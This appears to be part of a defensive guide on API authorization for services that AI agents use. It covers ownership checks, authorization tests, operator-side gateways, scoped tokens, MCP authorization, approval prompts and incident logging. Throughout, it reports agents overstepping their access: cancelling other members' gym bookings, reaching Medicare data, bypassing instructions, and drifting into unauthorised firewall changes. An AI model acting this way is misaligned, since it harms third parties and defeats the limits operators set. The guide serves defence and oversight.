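    searchCatalogue: anyone
    renewLoan:   member, if the loan is hers and has under 2 renewals
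    cancelHold:  member, if the hold is hers; staff, any hold
    waiveFine:   staff

handle(request):
    rule = rules[request.operation]
    if rule does not exist: return 403
    caller = callerFromToken(request.token)
    record = findRecord(request)
    if rule does not allow caller to use record: return 403
    run request.operation on record
```

This removes the ability to cancel strangers' holds or waive fines. It also enforces the limit on renewals, because a rule can refer to facts about the record as well as to the caller's role. A gym could similarly compare a class's date with the last date open for booking. OWASP prefers these rules to rules based on roles alone, which handle object-level decisions poorly.

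CISA and its partners warn that no simple library or security function can prevent missing object-level checks, because each use case is unique. This is compatible with OWASP's advice, since a shared component can ensure that the server applies some rule to every request, but someone who knows the service still has to choose the rule. If a developer writes only "cancelHold: member", the flaw remains, but it is easier to spot because a reviewer can read ten rules in one file instead of searching through ten functions.

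An application can also check the wrong user, permission or record, which Chandramouli and Butcher call incorrect authorization. The code above reduces this risk by running the operation on the same record it has just checked. Callers can encode the same web address in several ways, so CISA recommends that every part of the system decode it identically before the check. Otherwise the check might approve one operation while the server runs another.

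Sometimes the owner can avoid accepting a record's identifier. OWASP suggests finding records through the caller's verified identity where possible. The library could let a member cancel "my hold on this novel", and the server would search only her own holds. An agent could then no longer cancel a stranger's hold by transposing two digits in an identifier.

Long random identifiers would also prevent that accident, since a mistyped one would almost certainly match nothing. CISA recommends them but says developers should not use them as a security control.

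Larger organisations have to decide where to put the shared check. Chandramouli and Butcher compare three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| One central gateway for all APIs | one place to audit | its failure stops every API, and callers who get behind it avoid the check |
| Central gateway for authentication, applications for authorization | teams can change their own rules quickly | harder to confirm that every team enforces its rules |
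| A gateway beside each application | hardest to bypass | more work for each team and many more checks |

They favour the last arrangement for organisations that put security first. With either of the others, servers should accept only requests that come through the gateway. For a library with one application, the framework's own shared component is probably enough.

Finer checks quickly add work. An operation may correctly show a member her loan but also return a note meant only for staff. The server can prevent this by checking each field of a reply separately, but a reply with five fields then needs six decisions instead of one. Chandramouli and Butcher expect only sophisticated organisations to do this, and only for high-risk data.

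### An inventory of what is running

The shared check protects only the hosts that use it, so the owner has to find the rest. According to Chandramouli and Butcher, most organisations have gaps in their API inventories, even if they manage other inventories well. Separate teams build APIs without telling each other, and companies inherit more through mergers.

An owner can look for operations in the code, the gateway's settings and live traffic, but each source misses some. The library's code includes waiveFine but not an operation that now exists only on an old machine. The gateway's settings show where it forwards requests but omit hosts that callers reach directly. Live traffic shows only the operations people use, so it can miss exportMembers, which may go a year without a call. The library therefore also needs to scan its network and check the machines it pays for and the web addresses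 registered in its name.

Discussing the Medicare case, Dan Schiappa of the security firm Arctic Wolf told SC Media that owners have to account for all endpoints, "even the ones that humans may never encounter". An inventory based on what the website's visitors do would omit those endpoints.

Chandramouli and Butcher recommend recording an owner for each API, along with the machines it runs on, its traffic and its errors. Tools should regularly compare the declared operations with live traffic. To keep the inventory current, an organisation can refuse to deploy an application until its developers supply a description naming the permission each operation requires. The shared check can take its rules from the same description.

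After finding exportMembers, the library still has to remove it. To do that, it has to see who still calls the old host, help them move off it, and shut the host down. Shutting it down can break a partner's software. If the library can't do that yet, it can put the shared check in front of the host and block every other route to it.

The inventory would also show that waiveFine has no rule, but it would not reveal the flaw in cancelHold, which appears on every list as an ordinary operation.

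### Public functions with few rights

Role and ownership checks do not protect a function that anyone may use, such as the library's makeReport. The library could run this function as a separate program, under an account that can read only two layout files and a table of monthly lending totals. A request for the server's settings file would then fail even if the developers forgot to check the layout's name.

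Chandramouli and Butcher similarly suggest splitting a program that handles several callers' credentials into parts that each hold one credential, so that nobody can trick one part into using another's.

The library should still accept only listed inputs. For APIs with a query language, such as GraphQL, Chandramouli and Butcher recommend allowing only approved queries. Owners can also limit the period a query covers and the number of results. These limits block requests that nobody foresaw, including honest ones. The Medicare case, for example, began with an honest question about spending. If aggregate figures are safe to release, an owner can publish the whole table as a file and let people do their own calculations, which leaves no query function to exploit.

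Separate accounts add some work, since the library would have to maintain another program and update a table of totals. In return, a mistake in makeReport would expose little that isn't already public. Separate accounts would not remove any of the members' three unintended powers, because none of them depends on makeReport.

Some owners rely instead on a web application firewall, which compares requests with the signatures of known attacks. A firewall can stop many attempts at SQL injection, but Chandramouli and Butcher consider it largely ineffective against new attacks. A firewall also wouldn't stop a member from cancelling a stranger's hold.

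### Tests that must fail

An authorization test should attempt a forbidden action and pass only if the server refuses. If Anna and Ben are both members, the library's most useful test is short:

```
test that Anna cannot cancel Ben's hold:
    hold = placeHold(as Ben)
    reply = cancelHold(hold, as Anna)
    expect reply is 403
    expect hold still exists
```

The library should run such tests on every release. OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* attributes most authorization problems to developers adding or changing features in later releases without working out the effect on permissions.

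OWASP's method starts with a file that lists each operation and the roles that may use it. A program reads the file and tries every operation with every role. In the worked example, a small message service has four operations and three roles, so the program tries 12 combinations. The sample report shows that an ordinary user could delete a message, because the service returned a 200 (success) instead of the 403 (forbidden) specified in the file.

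However, the example always uses message number 1, so it tests roles but not ownership. An owner who copied it unchanged would catch the flaw in waiveFine but miss the one in cancelHold. OWASP mentions that the file can have a third dimension for data, which the library needs to distinguish Anna's holds from Ben's. The library should also block any release that contains an operation the file does not list.

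Most of the work is deciding the correct result for each combination and maintaining a copy of the system to test on. Commercial scanners reduce this work only partly, and CISA cautions that some cannot detect these flaws and others need special configuration. Scanners that can detect them often base their tests on the API's documentation, so they may miss whatever it omits. Researchers have released open-source testing tools, such as *A2CT*, which checks for both function-level and object-level flaws.

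NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* (2025) reports that penetration testers often receive accounts for several roles but still tend to overlook access control flaws, which take manual effort to find. The security consultancy proposes starting from abuse cases, which describe what a dishonest user might try. For APIs that agents use, the library should also describe what an honest but persistent assistant might try.

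An owner can let an agent do some of this exploring. The library could give the agent an ordinary member's account on a copy of its system and ask it to get a popular book sooner. A program would then check whether any other member's records had changed. The copy should use invented data and have no internet connection, because agents in supposedly isolated tests have attacked real systems.

One run is not enough. In Aikido's simulated gym, the agent cancelled another member's reservation in two of ten conversations. If the true rate were 20%, a single run would miss the flaw 80% of the time, and the chance of finding it in ten independent runs would be

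1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If an agent found a flaw in 3% of runs, a rate that Aikido's small sample does not rule out, ten runs would find it only 26% of the time. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that no flaw exists. Exploration can still uncover cases that nobody thought to write down, and once an agent finds a flaw, the owner should add a fixed test for it.

### Undoing actions and noticing odd ones

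Some flaws will remain after these steps, so the owner should make mistakes easy to reverse. The library could keep a cancelled hold's place in the queue for a day and email the borrower a link to restore it. At the gym, Bird's agent could cancel a stranger's place but could not restore it.

A delay makes the next reader wait a day longer for the book. For rarer and more serious actions, the server could ask the member to confirm through a separate channel, although an agent that can read her email could confirm on her behalf. The library can easily reverse a waived fine if it keeps a record of the original debt, but it cannot undo the export of a membership list once somebody has read it.

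Owners also need to detect unintended use. CISA recommends learning what normal traffic looks like and setting alerts for departures from it. It notes that bursts of 403 and 404 replies often mean that someone is guessing addresses. Such monitoring would catch an agent that tries many wrong addresses, but not one that cancels a stranger's hold on the first attempt.

Chandramouli and Butcher recognise that an attack can consist of a sequence of requests that each pass every validation test. But the minimum log they recommend contains only the time, caller, endpoint and status. In such a log, Anna cancelling Ben's hold looks the same as Anna cancelling her own. The library would also have to record which hold she cancelled and whose it was.

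If a server can tell that the caller is not the owner, it can refuse the request instead of raising an alarm. Monitoring is more useful for patterns that no single rule forbids, such as one token accessing 40 members' records in an hour, or an account that has never opened a staff page waiving a fine. Rate limits slow down bulk activity, but they do not stop exportMembers, which returns the whole list in a single response.

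The first warning may come from outside the organisation, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did. CISA recommends a formal programme for receiving such reports. This costs less than most of these measures, but it only works if somebody reads the messages promptly.

### Should agents get complete documentation?

An owner has good reasons to publish every operation in an API. An agent that knows the correct operation has less reason to search page scripts or guess addresses, and it can learn from documentation about limits that it cannot infer, such as a maximum of two renewals per loan. Outsiders also scrutinize published operations more.

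The argument against a complete reference is that it also helps attackers. Barracuda (2023), a security vendor, warns that developers sometimes protect an API but leave its documentation open, and that attackers can use the documentation to work out a way in. CodeWall says its attack on McKinsey's assistant began with documentation that anyone could read.

The experiments weaken both arguments somewhat. Documentation barely helped Bechard and colleagues' agents on well-known platforms, so withholding it may not limit a capable agent for long. Documentation helped more on the least common platform and in Peng's tests, and a local library's API is closer to those cases. Aikido's test showed that stating a limit does not ensure that agents respect it.

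Most owners would probably do best to document, for each caller, every operation that caller may use. The library's members and their agents would see each of their operations, its limits and whether they can undo it. Librarians would also see waiveFine and reorderHolds. The library could generate both versions from the rules in its shared check. It should fix known flaws first, because clear instructions for a faulty operation would help more callers use it.

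Chandramouli and Butcher call security through obscurity "no security at all" but still advise making a system's internal details hard to discover. They also recommend returning the same 403 error whether a record does not exist or the caller is not allowed to see it. This hides which records exist, but an agent that mistyped a record number cannot tell what went wrong, so it may keep trying.

### Blocking agents or giving them an interface

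Owners have understandable reasons to keep agents out. A gym with a faulty booking system may wait months for its supplier to fix it. Agents can also book popular classes the moment they open, before other members can. CISA suggests using CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, where feasible to limit invalid automated requests.

Blocking works poorly against an agent acting for a real member, because the agent can use the member's browser and token. Chandramouli and Butcher warn that legitimate and malicious traffic are especially hard to tell apart on APIs meant for programs, where "human versus computer checks are irrelevant". A block can also send agents elsewhere, as the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's firewall did.

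The owner can instead openly offer agents a set of operations, called a sanctioned interface. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend that servers identify both the person and the software behind each request. The library could then see that a request came from Anna's agent, set separate limits for it, and block it without blocking Anna.

The owner has to pay to build such an interface and then maintain it. If it offers too little, agents will probably return to the website or find another way around it, as happened with the narrow catalogue of tools in Bechard and colleagues' experiment. The website needs the same checks as the new interface, because nothing forces an agent to use the new one.

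For the library, a sanctioned interface is the better long-term choice, as long as it covers what members commonly ask for and uses the shared check. Blocking makes sense while a serious flaw remains unfixed, or against a particular caller that keeps probing. The gym's fairness problem needs a different remedy. A cap on bookings per member or a lottery for popular classes would treat everyone alike, and the gym would not have to work out who is using an agent.

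## What the operator of an agent can do

The operator of an agent is the person or company that sets it up and runs it. Operators can control which requests their agents are able to send, but they cannot add the missing ownership check to the library's server and usually have no way of knowing that it is missing.

Official guidance often starts with the choice of task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but it would not have helped at the gym, where a stranger lost a place even though booking a class is a very low-risk task.

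OWASP (2025) published a list of ten risks for agentic applications, including tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privileges. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. This principle extends least privilege by also limiting how much the agent decides on its own.

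### A web client or a list of tools

An agent with a general web client, such as a browser or a terminal, can send any request it can compose, so only the server limits what it can do. If the operator provides a fixed list of tools instead, the agent picks a tool and fills in values, and ordinary software builds the request. An agent that only has tools for viewLoan and renewLoan cannot call waiveFine, even if it has read its address in a page script.

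A list of permitted operations does not limit which records those operations can act on. If Anna's agent also had a cancelHold tool that accepted any number, it could still cancel Ben's hold by transposing two digits.

A short list of permitted tools can also fail to limit an agent if one of those tools is broad. In Bechard and colleagues' experiment, the ability to run a script on the server was enough. A tool that fetches any web address, like the scanning service in Cable and colleagues' records, is similarly broad.

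The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may gain access beyond their intended privileges when a list is incomplete or out of date, so someone has to review the list whenever the tools change.

### A gateway that checks the record

To limit records as well as operations, the operator can run a gateway on its own side, a program that receives the agent's calls and decides whether to send them on. Suppose Anna asks her agent to renew loans 2051 and 2087. The gateway could work like this:

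```
task 318, for Anna, ends at 17:00
    viewLoan:   loan 2051 or 2087
    renewLoan:  loan 2051 or 2087, once each

handle(call):
    log the call
    if the task has ended: refuse
    rule = rules[call.operation]
    if rule does not exist: refuse
    if rule does not allow call.loan: refuse
    request = build(call.operation, call.loan)
    add Anna's token to request
    reply = send request to the library's current host
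    log the reply
```

The gateway builds the request itself and never forwards text that the agent wrote. The agent supplies only the name of an operation and a loan number, so it cannot change the method, add a field or choose another host.

With two operations and two loans, the agent can make only four calls. None of them cancels a hold, waives a fine or exports the membership list, so the agent has lost all three unintended powers. The library's server still has the same flaws, but the operator did not need to know about any of them to limit the agent this way.

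A smaller flaw remains. The server accepts a third renewal of a loan, and the gateway has no count of earlier renewals. If viewLoan returns that count, the gateway can check it first and reject the request if the loan has already been renewed twice. This works only for limits that the library has published.

The result depends on the agent having neither Anna's token nor another network path. If it can find her token in a settings file and connect to the internet directly, it can bypass the gateway and use all three powers again.

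An open connection is a risk even when the agent has no token. Anyone can call the library's makeReport function, and OpenAI's agent had no account at the Medicare portal. The operator can run the agent in a container, an isolated environment on a computer, and let it connect only to the gateway. But users may be able to turn such isolation off. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenClaw's users can switch off its sandbox, which isolates the code it runs.

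A July 2026 revision of MCP made part of the gateway's work easier for MCP tools. Software can now route requests by a header that names the method, without inspecting the whole message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A sample call in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* also has the tool's name in a header, but the argument values are in the body. A gateway could therefore block waiveFine by reading only the headers, but it would have to read the body to see a loan number.

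The gateway should check permissions on every call. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent whose software checked permissions only at start-up and stored the decisions. An attacker who took over one component could use those stored decisions to reach sensitive account functions.

### An identity and a token for one task

The gateway above sends Anna's own token, so the library cannot distinguish her agent's requests from her own. NIST's *Back to the Future* criticises this common practice for leaving nobody clearly accountable. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also recommends short-lived tokens with narrow rights, since anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it.

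OAuth has a standard way to get such a token, called token exchange (RFC 8693). When the task starts, the gateway contacts the library's authorization server, which issues tokens. It sends one token that identifies Anna and another that identifies the agent, and it can ask for a particular scope and name the server where it will use the new token. If the authorization server agrees, the new token might contain this:

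```
subject:   Anna
actor:     Anna's agent, task 318
audience:  the library's current API
scope:     loans:write
expires:   in 10 minutes
```

The library can now distinguish Anna from her agent and block either one without blocking the other. However, the standard also permits tokens that name only Anna, and it leaves the tokens' scope and lifetime to the authorization server.

The scope is still loans:write, which covers cancelling holds and waiving fines. A second standard, rich authorization requests (RFC 9396), lets a program ask for something more exact. The API's owner defines a type of permission and the fields that describe it. For the library, a request could contain:

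```
type:     library-loan
actions:  view, renew
loans:    2051, 2087
```

A bank could likewise use this standard to authorise the $100 payment to Bob and no other transfer.

Both standards are of limited value to an operator because they need the owner's cooperation. The library would have to define the loan permission, issue tokens that contain it and check every request against it. The old host would ignore the extra detail in the tokens. An owner able to make these changes could more easily add the missing line to cancelHold.

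The table compares these arrangements. In the second and third rows, the agent holds the token itself and can connect to the library directly.

| What the agent has | Cancelling a stranger's hold | Waiving a fine | Exporting members from the old host |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web client and Anna's token | works | works | works |
| Ten-minute token with loans:write | works until it expires | works until it expires | works until it expires |
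| Ten-minute token for the two loans, enforced by the current host | blocked | blocked | works until it expires |
| Gateway only, with no token and no other path | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Gateway, plus a readable token and an open connection | works | works | works |

There is no reliable count of how many APIs enforce either standard. Some identity products support them, but the API's server still has to act on the token's contents. NIST briefly mentions rich authorization requests as a response to coarse scopes and describes both products and standards as still evolving.

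NIST's own work on agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. By mid-November, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and invited more. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and its page uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of AI.)

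The project starts with agents inside companies and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. A gym or library that receives requests from its members' agents will therefore wait longer for the project's guidance.

### What MCP requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in force since July, makes authorization optional. MCP servers that support it over HTTP should follow the protocol's version of OAuth, while those that run as local programs should take their credentials from the computer's environment. An agent with a terminal may be able to read those credentials too, as NordLayer's coding assistant did when it retrieved all of a computer's environment variables.

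Where the OAuth rules apply, each token is valid for only one MCP server. The client must name that server when it requests the token, and the server must not accept or pass on tokens issued for other servers. A token leaked from the library's MCP server should therefore not work on a bank's.

The MCP server also needs its own credentials to call the library's API. If those credentials cover every member's account, the server can become a confused deputy.

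When a server refuses a request because the client lacks permission, it should name the scopes that the request needs. A client acting for a user should then ask for a new token that combines these with the scopes it requested before. This gives an agent a proper way to respond to a refusal instead of trying to get around it. But the agent's permissions grow with each new token, so a cautious operator will have a person or a fixed rule decide whether to ask for more.

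*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the revision documents how clients can request refresh tokens, which let software obtain new access tokens during long tasks. A ten-minute limit on access tokens offers little protection if the agent also holds a refresh token, so the gateway should keep both tokens.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, a fourfold increase during the year. This figure shows that the protocol is popular, but not how many servers use its optional authorization. A server that uses it can still fail to check whose loan a request refers to.

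### Asking a person first

After the gym case became public, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may involve third-party services or other users. It also advised organisations to set clear approval points for higher-risk activities.

At the library, the agent could renew Anna's loans without asking, since she can always return a book early. Cancelling a hold should need her approval because she may not be able to get her place in the queue back. Payments and anything that affects another member should also need her approval.

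There are few good measurements of how well people review such requests. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start clicking "allow" without thinking. It compares this with an attack in which someone keeps sending login prompts until the victim accepts one. The comparison is plausible, but NIST gives no figures for agents.

Shi and colleagues' tests of Progent provide some indirect evidence, because the few attacks that succeeded under automatic approval failed when a person reviewed the rules. However, few rule changes needed approval, and a participant in a security experiment probably pays more attention than a busy employee.

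How useful approval is also depends on what the prompt contains. "Cancel hold 4417?" would not help Anna if she does not remember that her own hold is number 4471. If the gateway can look up her holds, it can show her the book's title or warn her that 4417 is not one of hers. SpruceID, which sells identity software, recommended to NIST that a request for extra rights should make sense on its own, so that someone can review it later without reading the whole conversation.

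The gateway must then send exactly the call that Anna approved. If the agent can change the number afterwards, her approval means nothing.

A clear prompt asking Bird for approval would probably have prevented the cancellation at the gym. He told the agent to reverse it once he learned what had happened, so he would likely have refused a request to remove the person.

### Instructions to stop and report

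Instructions cost little and apply even where the operator has no gateway. For an agent that uses websites, they could read:

"Use only the user's own records. Do not test anything on live records. If your access seems wider than the owner would expect, or the site refuses you twice, stop and report what you sent and what came back."

Such an instruction may help an agent that would otherwise not know what the limits are. The sentence about testing is there because both Bird's agent and Aikido's described their cancellations as tests.

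An agent can report that its access is too wide only if it notices. If it transposes two digits in a request, it receives the usual 200 response and has nothing to report. An agent may also know about a limit and continue anyway, as Aikido's did in some conversations. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

On a long task, an instruction to stop when something looks wrong may fail if no single step looks wrong. Deng and colleagues demonstrated that a request for a basic security check on OpenClaw could lead to unauthorised firewall changes and then a complete outage, even though each tool call seemed justifiable on its own. This was one demonstration, so it does not show how often agents drift in this way.

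An operator could measure the instruction's effect by running the same requests with and without it in a simulated gym. Until someone does this on a large scale, it is safer to treat the instruction as a supplement to the gateway.

The rest of the system should also support the instruction. When a gateway blocks a call, it could reply, "This task does not allow that call. Report this to Anna." Progent's default message instead encourages the agent to try other tools. The operator should accept the report as a proper end to the task, because software that automatically restarts every unfinished run would give the agent more chances to find a way around the restriction.

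### A log that can reconstruct an incident

A good minimum for an agent's log is what the agent requested, what it got back and what task it was meant to be doing. Arti Raman of the security company Portal26 named these three items when discussing the Medicare case. She told SC Media that most organisations could not show them within hours, though she has a commercial interest in saying so. The operator should also record who was acting and why the gateway allowed or refused the call.

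| Part of the log | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Anna, 14:02: "Renew my two loans" |
| Identity | Anna's agent, task 318, acting for Anna |
| Request | renewLoan, loan 2051, sent to the library's current host at 14:03 |
| Decision | allowed, because the task includes this loan |
| Reply | 200, with the new due date |

The log should record the task in Anna's own words. Andy Kotz, describing comments that two industry coalitions sent to NIST, writes that logs need to separate what a person intended from what an agent did. If the agent had cancelled hold 4417, the operator could see from the log that Anna never asked for it.

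The gateway should write the log and store it where the agent cannot change it. An agent's own summary is a poor substitute because it can leave out failed attempts and detours.

A shared identity can also make a detailed log misleading. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical attack through a procurement agent with broad rights, in which the records look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

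Complete logs are also a risk because the replies in them may contain personal data. The operator should remove tokens, restrict who can read the log and set a date for deleting it. The date should not be too early, because OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only weeks after it happened.

Staff should review refused calls as well as successful ones. A single refusal may come from a mistyped number, but a run of different refused operations suggests that the agent is looking for another way to reach its goal.

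### Telling the owner

If an agent has used access that the owner probably did not intend, the operator should stop the agent and save the log. Nobody should repeat the request to confirm the flaw, because a second cancellation would take away another member's place.

The operator should then contact the owner's security team. Some sites list a contact in a file called security.txt, but a telephone call to the manager may be quicker for a gym or a small library. The message should give:

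- the time of each request, with its time zone
- the host, operation and records involved
- the requests and replies, without working tokens
- what the agent changed, and any data the operator still holds
- the name of someone who can answer questions

It also helps to suggest fixes, as in Bird's email to the gym's software supplier. The operator should send the first message before finishing its investigation, because a delay, such as the one of about a month in the Medicare case, leaves the flaw open to other callers.

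In an early message, the operator should say what it has not yet checked. "We have found no evidence that the agent read passwords" can mean either that somebody searched every reply or that nobody has looked. OpenAI's early assurance about credentials in the Medicare case did not match its later statement.

If a third person is affected, the library is usually best placed to contact him. It can restore Ben's hold and explain what happened, while Anna's operator may know only his hold number.

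### How much usefulness to give up

Tight limits can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In Bechard and colleagues' experiment, agents with a catalogue of ready-made tools completed fewer than half as many tasks as agents with a single tool that could send any request. A better catalogue would narrow the difference, but someone would have to build it and keep it up to date.

The library's gateway also prevents some helpful actions. If the agent cannot renew loan 2051 because another reader is waiting, it can only tell Anna. It cannot look for a second copy and place a hold on it.

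For common tasks, the operator can keep this effort low by writing a rule once and filling in the record numbers each time. This should be worthwhile for a company whose agents renew thousands of subscriptions or update thousands of orders. Software that writes rules for each task may eventually help with less common work.

Open-ended research is harder to restrict because nobody can list in advance every site the agent will need. The operator can give the agent a web client but no credentials, block requests to anything except public pages and published data, and make it stop after repeated refusals. Some risk would remain, since the Medicare agent was also looking for a published statistic without an account. When the agent needs to log in or change something, it can hand that step to a separate agent behind a gateway.

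Anna is unlikely to build any of this herself, so she depends on the company that makes her assistant. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure option is also easy. In the meantime, she can run the agent in a browser profile with no saved logins and have it ask for her approval before any action that changes something. She would then have to log in to the library and renew the two books herself, or let the agent into that one account and accept that it could cancel Ben's hold.
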